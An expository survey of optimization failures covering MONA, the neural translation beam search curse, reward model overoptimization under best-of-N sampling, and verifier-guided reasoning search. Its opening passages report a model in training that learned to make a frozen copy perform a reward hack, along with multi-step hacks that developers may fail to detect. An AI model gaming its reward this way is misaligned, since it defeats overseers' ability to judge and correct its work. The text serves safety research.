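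For this reason, the MONA paper does not recommend the method for current systems and suggests better monitoring first. That makes it difficult to say when developers should switch to MONA. As long as they can spot multi-step hacks, they can correct the reward and keep the benefits of a long horizon. Once they can't, systems with long horizons will look better on every measure developers have, and the argument for giving up that performance will depend on a danger nobody can observe.

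The overseer's method matters as much as the overseer's skill, because approval can bring the long horizon back. Suppose the overseer waits to see what happens and sets the approval equal to the rewards that follow:

$$r^A(s_i,a_i)=\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T.$$

The one-step objective is then the full return $G_i$ again, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues found that less direct feedback from outcomes is risky too. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task after each first step, and its result served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to take first steps that led the frozen copy to perform the hack.

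In the safest option they describe, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only actions that would help them do it. This restricts the system to plans the overseers could carry out. In their main experiments, the overseer instead judged how useful an action seemed without seeing its consequences. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than producing one. A prediction market could judge more complicated plans, but traders might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid up its price without telling anyone why.

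Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers, trained on sample runs, predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had only a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

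## Translation systems whose best-scoring output is empty

Neural translation systems of the late 2010s had an accidental safeguard similar to MONA's deliberately shortened horizon. They used a quick, approximate search for the output that their model gave the highest probability, and they translated well. When researchers replaced it with a search that always found the most probable output, that output was empty for more than half of the test sentences.

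### How a translation gets its score

A neural translation model builds a sentence one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a stop symbol that ends the sentence. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) gives the rule that all such models use to score a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$. They multiply the probabilities of its tokens or, equivalently, add the logarithms:

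$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x).$$

Each token's probability is below 1, so every extra token lowers the score. If a good translation has 20 tokens, counting the stop symbol, each with probability 0.8, its probability is $0.8^{20}\approx 0.0115$. An empty translation consists of the stop symbol alone, so it scores higher if the model gives that symbol a probability above 0.0115 at the start. The empty output can score highest even when its probability is only 2 per cent, because the model divides the other 98 per cent among a huge number of different sentences.

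### Beam search step by step

In each round, a beam search of width $k$ extends its candidates by every possible next token and keeps the $k$ with the highest probabilities so far. A candidate that ends in the stop symbol stays as it is, and the search ends when such a candidate has the highest probability.

The table shows a made-up example in which a system translates a German sentence about heavy rain at two beam widths. It lists the candidates the search keeps after each round.

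| Round | Width 2 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It 0.50, There 0.20 | It 0.50, There 0.20, Rain 0.10, (stop) 0.08 |
| 2 | It is 0.30, It rains 0.15 | It is 0.30, It rains 0.15, There is 0.12, (stop) 0.08 |
| 3 | It is raining 0.18, It is pouring 0.09 | It is raining 0.18, It is pouring 0.09, (stop) 0.08, It rains heavily 0.07 |
| 4 | It is raining heavily 0.07, It is raining hard 0.06 | (stop) 0.08 is now on top, so the search ends |
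| 5 | It is raining heavily (stop) 0.06 | |

At width 2, the search drops the empty output in the first round and returns a good translation. At width 4, the empty output survives the first round. Its probability stays at 0.08 while the other candidates lose probability with each new word, and by the fourth round it has the highest probability. The wider search therefore returns the empty output, which is useless as a translation but scores 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the good translation.

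### The beam search curse

In older statistical translation systems, a wider beam had usually improved both the scores and the quality of translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width in neural systems for eight language pairs. As the beam widened, the scores kept improving, but in almost every case quality peaked and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Researchers now call this decline the beam search curse.

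Researchers usually measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also appear in a human translation, with a penalty if the output is too short. In an English-to-French experiment in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020), BLEU fell from 36.4 at a beam width of 5 to 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500.

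### An exact search

Even a very wide beam search can miss the translation the model scores highest. Stahlberg and Byrne needed a search guaranteed to find it, but there are far too many possible translations to check each one. They relied on the fact that a translation's score can only fall as it gets longer. Their program first runs an ordinary beam search and uses the score of the result as a threshold. It then searches depth-first, extending one partial translation at a time and abandoning it once its score drops below the threshold, since adding more tokens cannot raise the score. Whenever the program finds a finished translation that beats the threshold, it raises the threshold to that translation's score. It also tries the stop symbol before any other token, which tends to raise the threshold early and rule out more translations.

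The experiment measured how often each search missed the highest-scoring output when a standard model translated 2,169 English news sentences into German.

| Search | Search errors | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (width 1) | 73.58% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.68% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Beam search with a width of 100 took ten times as long as with a width of 10 and still made errors on 53.62 per cent of the sentences.

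Most of these errors were lucky, because they kept the system from returning an empty translation. Beam search at width 10 practically never returned an empty output, so the sentences whose top-scoring output was empty count as errors, and they account for 51.8 of the 57.7 percentage points. The search missed a non-empty translation that scored higher than its own on only about 6 per cent of sentences, compared with about 22 per cent for greedy search. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 therefore removed most of the ordinary errors and left the lucky ones in place, which is why BLEU rose.

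A beam of width 100 can miss the empty output only if that output has a probability of 1 per cent or less. The candidates in any one round are alternatives to each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 100 of them can have more than 1 per cent each. Since so few errors disappeared between widths 10 and 100, most of the winning empty outputs probably had less than 1 per cent and scored highest because the alternatives had even lower probabilities. At an average of 0.8 per token, a translation of 40 tokens has a probability of about 0.00013. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the top-rated output was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

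Three other systems, with different architectures, also had empty top-rated outputs for between 25.8 and 47.7 per cent of the sentences. The largest and best of them had the lowest figure. Forbidding empty outputs did not solve the problem, because the score favours short outputs in general. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the top-rated outputs were only slightly longer than that.

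In a further test, exact search had to return an output of the same length as beam search's. Both methods scored 37.0 BLEU on the 48 per cent of sentences for which results were available. With length fixed, beam search's remaining errors did not measurably lower the score.

### A bad objective behind a narrow search

By this test, the failure under exact search is clearly objective-driven. The stated objective is the model's probability, and the empty output that the planner picks scores higher on it than a good translation does. The search correctly found the highest-scoring output, and the planner ranked finished candidates by the stated objective itself, so there was no separate estimate that could be wrong.

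Beam search avoids empty translations because it often fails to find the highest-scoring output. Fortuitous search errors were rare in Germann and colleagues' experiment, but here they occur in about half of all sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they call highly unsatisfactory. An engineer who uses BLEU to choose the beam width will pick one that hides the scoring fault, as a horizon of 12 did in the fork example.

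One could object that the empty output scores best because of an estimation error, which a better model would fix. The model's probability estimates how often human translators would produce each sentence, and they almost never produce an empty translation. Whether this objection is right depends on why the empty output scores so well.

### Why useless outputs can be the most probable

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can assign its highest probability to a useless output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contains, instead of a translation, one of 10 bad outputs chosen at random. Each good translation then has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$, so the good translations are the most probable outputs as long as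 $\varepsilon$ is below one third. Other tasks, such as writing the abstract of a scientific paper, have many more good answers. If there are $2^{100}$ of them, a bad output becomes the most probable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $10^{-29}$. One bad example in a trillion would be more than enough, even though random sampling from this model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

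Ambiguity causes the empty output to score best, because the many versions of a good answer share the probability, while there is only one way to write nothing. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar measured ambiguity in translation and grammar correction by how much several human answers to the same input overlap. They found that it has major effects on how search behaves. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability their translation model gave to the empty output fell only moderately as source sentences got longer, while the probability of any one translation falls exponentially with length.

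Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, had earlier traced the curse to another useless output, copies of the source sentence. In two standard training sets, between 1.1 and 2.0 per cent of the "translations" largely copied the source. A model trained on such data gives a low probability to starting a copy. After about three copied tokens, however, it continues copying with near certainty, so a complete copy is only slightly less probable than its first few words. A wide beam can keep the copy past the improbable start, where a narrow beam would drop it, and the copy can then finish with the highest score. In their English-to-French system, the share of copies in the output rose from 2.6 per cent at width 1 to 3.5 per cent at width 20.

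Ott and colleagues trained translation models on a small set of clean data, to which they added examples that had a copy of the source sentence in place of a translation. Adding 1 per cent of these copies lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. Adding 10 per cent cut BLEU by more than half at every width except 1. When the models were trained on the clean data alone, quality kept improving as the beam got wider.

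That last result seems to contradict Stahlberg and Byrne, since clean data should not prevent empty outputs from scoring best. The likely explanation is that Ott and colleagues divided each score by the sentence's length, which removes the advantage of short outputs but not that of copies. The two findings would then concern different bad outputs, empty translations under one score and copies under the other. Both kinds score well partly because they have few variants to share their probability with.

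This bears on the objection about estimates, because a better model might not help. If the training data contain even slight noise of this kind, the problem comes from the instruction to return the single most probable output, and perfect probabilities would not fix it. But imperfect models also seem to contribute. Ott and colleagues found that their models spread probability over too many sentences, which lowers the score of each good one. They suspected that this makes copies more likely to score highest.

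### What beam search adds to the score

Meister and colleagues looked at the puzzle from the other side and asked what objective beam search would be solving exactly if its usual output were the right answer. They use a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is small for likely tokens and large for unlikely ones. Let $u_t(y_t)$ be the surprisal of the token chosen at step $t$. They proved that, as the weight $\lambda$ grows without limit, greedy search finds the output that maximizes

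$$\log P(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(u_t(y_t)-\min_{y'}u_t(y')\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is the squared difference between the chosen token's surprisal and that of the most likely token at the same step. A similar formula for sets of $k$ outputs gives beam search of width $k$. On its own, this nearly restates the algorithm, since an unlimited penalty forbids every choice the algorithm would not make.

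They also claim that such a penalty favours outputs that spread information evenly. Uniform information density, a hypothesis in cognitive science, holds that speakers prefer to do this over a sentence. An empty output concentrates all its surprisal in one step. If the stop symbol has a probability of 0.02 at the start, that step has a surprisal of about 3.9 nats, compared with about 0.22 nats per step in the earlier translation of 20 tokens at 0.8 each.

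| | Total surprisal | Sum of squared surprisals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 3.91 | 15.3 |
| Translation | 4.46 | 1.0 |

The empty output has a lower total surprisal, which is the ordinary score with its sign reversed, than the translation, so it ranks first. Adding the sum of squares to the objective, with any weight above about 0.04, ranks the translation first instead.

Meister and colleagues tried several such penalties. With a strong enough penalty, even exact search came close to the BLEU of a good beam search. At a beam width of 500, the better penalties kept BLEU at about 36, while plain beam search fell to 14.7. These results support the idea that narrow beams work because they avoid very unlikely tokens. The evidence that evenness itself helps is weaker, because the penalties that measured it most directly, by the variance of the surprisals or the differences between neighbouring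 ones, did worst. An empty output has only one step and therefore no variance, so the variance penalty does not penalize it.

### Repairing the objective

The most common fix is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens to give an average per token. In the example above, the empty output scores −3.91 and the translation scores −4.46/20, or −0.22, so the translation now scores much higher.

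Length normalization corrects the length of the output but not all of its other problems. On the subset where Stahlberg and Byrne could run exact search with normalization, it raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with width 10 and no normalization. In Koehn and Knowles's experiments, normalization improved the best result for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths. Copies of the source are one likely reason, because they are about as long as a correct translation.

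A more thorough repair gives up the search for the single most probable output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Kumar and Byrne introduced to machine translation in 2004, chooses the candidate that most resembles the other probable candidates. As Borgeaud and Emerson (2019) explain in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, it can be seen as an election in which every candidate $v$ votes for every candidate $c$:

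$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{v}P(v\mid x)\,\text{sim}(v,c).$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two sentences are, for example by BLEU. Suppose five paraphrases have a probability of 0.015 each and the empty output has 0.02. The ordinary rule selects the empty output because the probability of a real translation is divided among the paraphrases. If each pair of paraphrases has a similarity of 0.6, and none resembles the empty output, each paraphrase scores $0.015+4\times0.015\times0.6=0.051$, while the empty output still scores 0.02 and is not selected.

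Borgeaud and Emerson tested this on image captions. As beam width increased from 10 to 100, the BLEU score of ordinary beam search fell from 27.2 to 26.3, while that of a version of minimum Bayes risk decoding rose from 27.9 to 29.2. The comparison favors the second method, which chose captions by their BLEU similarity. Still, the rise is consistent with the expectation that a better objective should make additional search helpful again.

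In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) changed the training instead. In an ordinary model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so equally good continuations have to share the probability. They trained a model to estimate separately, for each token, whether it could continue a valid translation, so several tokens can have probabilities near 1 at once. They could also adjust how strongly training lowered the probabilities of tokens that did not appear in the reference translation.

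| German to English | Beam, width 4 | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.6 | 23.7 |
| Separate judgements | 39.3 | 39.1 |

These figures are for a weak push. Beam search did slightly worse than in the ordinary model, but exact search no longer ruined the translations. The other five translation directions showed the same large improvement under exact search. With a stronger push, exact search again returned translations that were too short. The improvement under the weak push is strong evidence that the original fault lay in the score, because only the model's training changed and the search stayed the same.

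### Whether the problem persists

Most of these experiments are several years old, and recent work offers little evidence on whether current models have the same fault. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the beam search curse as a limitation, but its citations for this are the experiments from 2017 and 2019. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested two large multilingual models, NLLB-200 and Tower+. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, roughly half of the languages benefited from a beam as wide as 7. Because of the earlier findings, Hirak and colleagues did not test wider beams, so their results cannot show what happens at a width of 100.

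For general language models, the newest exact searches appear to be those of Yoshida and colleagues, on models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. With LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, the top-rated output was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts. With Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16 and 7.7 per cent. That training evidently helps, perhaps because its examples always contain a full response, but it did not remove the underlying problem. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's top-rated output was a placeholder meaning that there was no output, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. The prompts that still led to empty outputs were mostly open-ended, as the explanation from ambiguity predicts.

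Chatbot users would rarely notice this fault. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a beam width of 2 to 5 is usually enough in practice, and open-ended text generation now mostly relies on sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. A model that gives the empty output a probability of 1 per cent will produce it in about one of every hundred samples, even if no other single output is more probable. The fault matters again when developers search harder for high scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) report in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that wider beams can also make results worse when the search runs over reasoning steps.

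## Language-model answers chosen by a reward model

Translation systems searched for outputs with a high probability, but developers of newer language models often search for outputs that get a high score from a second model. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N sampling. The language model independently writes N answers to the same prompt, where N is the search budget. The second model then scores the answers, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

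Several kinds of model can do the scoring. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. An outcome verifier estimates how likely a solution is to end in the correct answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a search program can drop weak solutions before the language model finishes writing them. All of these models learn from limited data and make mistakes.

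### One reward model, two optimizers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model's answers are optimized harder against a reward model's score. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the answers' gold score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

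They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimized model $\pi$ with the original $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the answers $y$ that the optimized model gives. For best-of-N it has an exact formula. If $u$ is the share of the original model's answers that score below the chosen one, then $u$ has density $N u^{N-1}$ (assuming no ties), and

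$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log N+(N-1)\log u\big]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This grows slowly, from 5.9 at 1,000 samples to 10 at 60,000. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that best fitted the gain in gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values of both. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the best-of-N curve for the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

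| Samples | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and the decline appears only after a great many more. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples before running the experiment up to 60,000, so the larger run tested the formula's predictions.

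Reinforcement learning took a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. KL is a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods optimize, because it counts every change to the language model, including changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more similar. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

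The optimizer has some effect on answer quality at a given proxy score, but most of the decline seems to come from the reward model and from how far the optimizer pushes the proxy score. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which supports this. Penalizing KL during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

### Why answers get worse instead of merely disappointing

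The optimizer's curse explains why the winning answer disappoints, but not why more search would lower its quality. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normal with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. It always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly.

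Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the decline must have another cause, most likely answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and an optimizer will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models produce such answers.

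A reward model that allowed for its own ignorance would not have this problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of all possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the optimizer may move at most $K$ in KL. No optimizer can then gain more than

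$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term is there because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $n$ normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average. Beyond that point the optimizer has no more information to use. The proof uses the same Bayesian remedy as Smith and Winkler, setting each answer's proxy score to its expected true reward given the comparisons. The expected true reward of the chosen answer then equals its expected proxy score, so extra optimization can stop helping but can't hurt on average. An ordinary reward model doesn't guarantee this, because nothing in its training pulls its scores towards the average for answers on which it has little data.

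Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's best gold score over all values of $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, too small a difference to choose between them. The square-root curve fitted better for the larger proxies. With either curve, the best gold score rises slowly as comparisons are added. Multiplying their number by 500 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

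The pattern was the same with an idealized form of reinforcement learning in place of best-of-N, which suggests that the limit comes from the data rather than the optimizer. However, this idealized version only reweighted answers the original model had already written. Real reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers it would almost never have produced, and the experiment did not test that.

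### When more samples must hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give guarantees that hold without assuming normal errors. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error over the original model's answers. Let $C$ measure how poorly the original model covers good answers, with 1 the best possible value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N compared with an ideal policy is at most about

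$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the risk that none of the N samples is good, and it shrinks as N grows. The second comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most N and the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt N$. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the sum is 0.11 at 100 samples, 0.04 at 1,000 and 0.32 at 100,000. A reward model can appear very accurate on typical answers and still fail when N is very large, because the samples then include rare answers that barely affected its average error.

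This is an upper bound, but Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow like $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. If the reward model is instead accurate on the rare answers, best-of-N keeps improving.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns as N grows: the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem allows any bounded true reward and states that it never changes direction more than once. That claim is too strong. It fails, for example, when the correct answers are exactly those whose proxy scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent.

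| Samples | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Here the true reward changes direction twice. The theorem needs another condition, such as true quality changing direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition is plausible for many reward models, but a developer who has found one peak can't be certain it is the only one.

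### Holding the optimizer back

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, was an early proposal for limiting optimization. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the options that a trusted base process would produce, whereas a maximizer takes the option with the highest score. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base process, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as large. If one in a million of the base process's answers is disastrous and $q$ is 1 per cent, the risk of picking a disastrous answer is at most one in 10,000, however inaccurate the scores are.

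Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, since it makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. But when developers raise N to improve the chance of finding a good answer, they also loosen the limit on the effect of the reward model's mistakes. With a quantilizer, they can draw more samples to estimate the top 1 per cent more precisely without changing $q$.

Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call inference-time pessimism. It gives an answer $y$ the probability

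$$\pi_0(y)\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, say that the language model gives four answers equally often and they score 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Caution | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
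| $\beta=0.5$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| $\beta=1$ | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| $\beta=4$ | 12.5% | 18.75% | 25% | 43.75% |

With little caution the method picks the top answer, as best-of-N does, and with more caution it spreads its choice over more answers. Extra samples only make the estimate of $\lambda$ and the final draw more accurate. In the earlier example, with $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is about 0.003, compared with about 0.04 for best-of-N with the best choice of N, again leaving out constants. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method kept its accuracy. However, the ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers usually don't know.

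Khalaf and colleagues hedge by choosing answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r_i}$, where $\lambda$ now sets how strongly to trust the score. In a synthetic test, they made the proxy agree with the true reward except in the top 5 per cent of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With the best $\lambda$, the expected true reward was about 10 per cent above that of ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards. In tests with proxies trained on labels from an established reward model, the tuned method kept the peak value where best-of-N declined. Where the proxy was always misleading, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the score. Their algorithm needs a sample of answers with true scores to find the best setting, so it suits developers who can run a slow, accurate judge for calibration but not for everyday use.

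### Searching over reasoning steps

Best-of-N wastes compute on finishing solutions that go wrong in the first line. Step-level beam search is meant to avoid this. It applies the beam search used in machine translation to whole reasoning steps, with a verifier's scores in place of probabilities.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions without guidance. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table gives the percentage-point difference in DeepSeekMath's coverage between the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels.

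| Difficulty | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Guided search starts ahead but falls far behind, especially on harder problems, where guidance should help most. To find out why, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome verifier. At each step, they had the model complete a partial solution several times to test whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, the program had at least one workable partial solution at some step but discarded all of them.

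Coverage is a demanding measure for guided search because repeated sampling gets credit for one correct solution among 32, even if nobody picks it out. This is the right measure when a proof checker or a set of tests can identify the correct solution. When a person wants a single answer, something still has to choose it, and the verifier's guidance may be worth more. The comparison also favours guided search in one respect, since it generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it kept and so used more computation to produce the same number of finished solutions.

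The theorem in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* describes how such a search loses its way. It concerns greedy search, with a beam width of one. Suppose that $n_+$ candidates can still reach the right answer and $n_-$ are dead ends. The verifier's scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and without the noise no viable candidate would lead a dead end by more than $\Gamma$. Then for any cutoff $\lambda$,

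$$P(\text{dead end chosen})\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{n_+}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{n_-}\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a noise bonus above $\lambda$. The second is the chance that at least one dead end gets a bonus above $\Gamma+\lambda$, which is enough to beat them all.

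With one viable candidate, 15 dead ends and $\Gamma=2\sigma$, the risk of choosing a dead end is at least 20 per cent, even with the best $\lambda$. A search cannot recover from a dead end, so the total risk grows with each step. If each of ten steps carries that risk, at most 11 per cent of searches avoid a dead end. With 63 dead ends instead of 15, the minimum risk per step rises to 39 per cent.

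However, a larger sample usually also contains more viable candidates. With 4 viable candidates and 60 dead ends, the same ratio as 1 to 15, the bound drops to 7 per cent. Drawing more candidates in the same ratio makes a greedy choice safer if all viable candidates are equally good, all dead ends are equally bad and all scores are equally noisy.

The same caution applies to a formula from Dalal and colleagues. They assume one correct candidate whose quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and calculate the largest useful number of candidates as

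$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This gives about 8 candidates when $\Delta=2\sigma$ and 91 when $\Delta=3\sigma$. With more candidates than this, the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. But the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the model draws, and even then the top scorer remains the best pick as long as all scores are equally noisy. For a search to do worse than no search, the scorer must systematically score certain wrong steps above correct ones, or its scores must be much noisier for some steps than for others.

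Their experiment shows that the effect of search on accuracy depends heavily on the scorer. They ran the same search on 5,975 reasoning questions, scoring steps either with a process reward model or by perplexity, a measure of how much probability the language model assigns to its own text. Going from a single sample to a beam width of 4 changed accuracy as follows.

| Language model | Process reward model | Perplexity |
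|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Llama | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Qwen | +3.4 points | about 0 |

The losses are less certain than the gains. For Llama with perplexity, the standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points.

### A verifier outside its subject

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that guided search can do worse than no search. The researchers used a process reward model trained on solutions to MATH problems, and applied it to other subjects as well. In one experiment, they raised the number of partial solutions and the number of candidates per solution together, from 1 to 8, on 100 problems from each of three sets. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, but accuracy with step scores began to fall at a budget of about 5 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and at about 3 on the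 science questions of SciQA.

Samples of 100 problems are small, but the full test sets, with five partial solutions and five candidates for each, gave a consistent picture.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | SciQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided sample | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% |
| Beam search, step scores | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% |
| Beam search, predicted outcome | 80.1% | 43.8% | 64.8% |
| Beam search, step scores, majority vote at the end | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% |
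| Stochastic guidance | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% |

On SciQA, the search with step scores did 11 points worse than a single unguided answer. Replacing the step scores with predictions of whether the solution would end correctly raised accuracy by 20 points, with the same language model and kind of search. Fadeeva and colleagues explain that a step can be correct without advancing the solution, such as when it restates the problem or lists the constraints again. A verifier that checks only for mistakes gives such a step a high score. The search with step scores also generated about 60 per cent more text than the search with predicted outcomes. Like the boat that kept hitting the same green blocks, it earns credit for each repeated step while the solution never finishes, or finishes badly.

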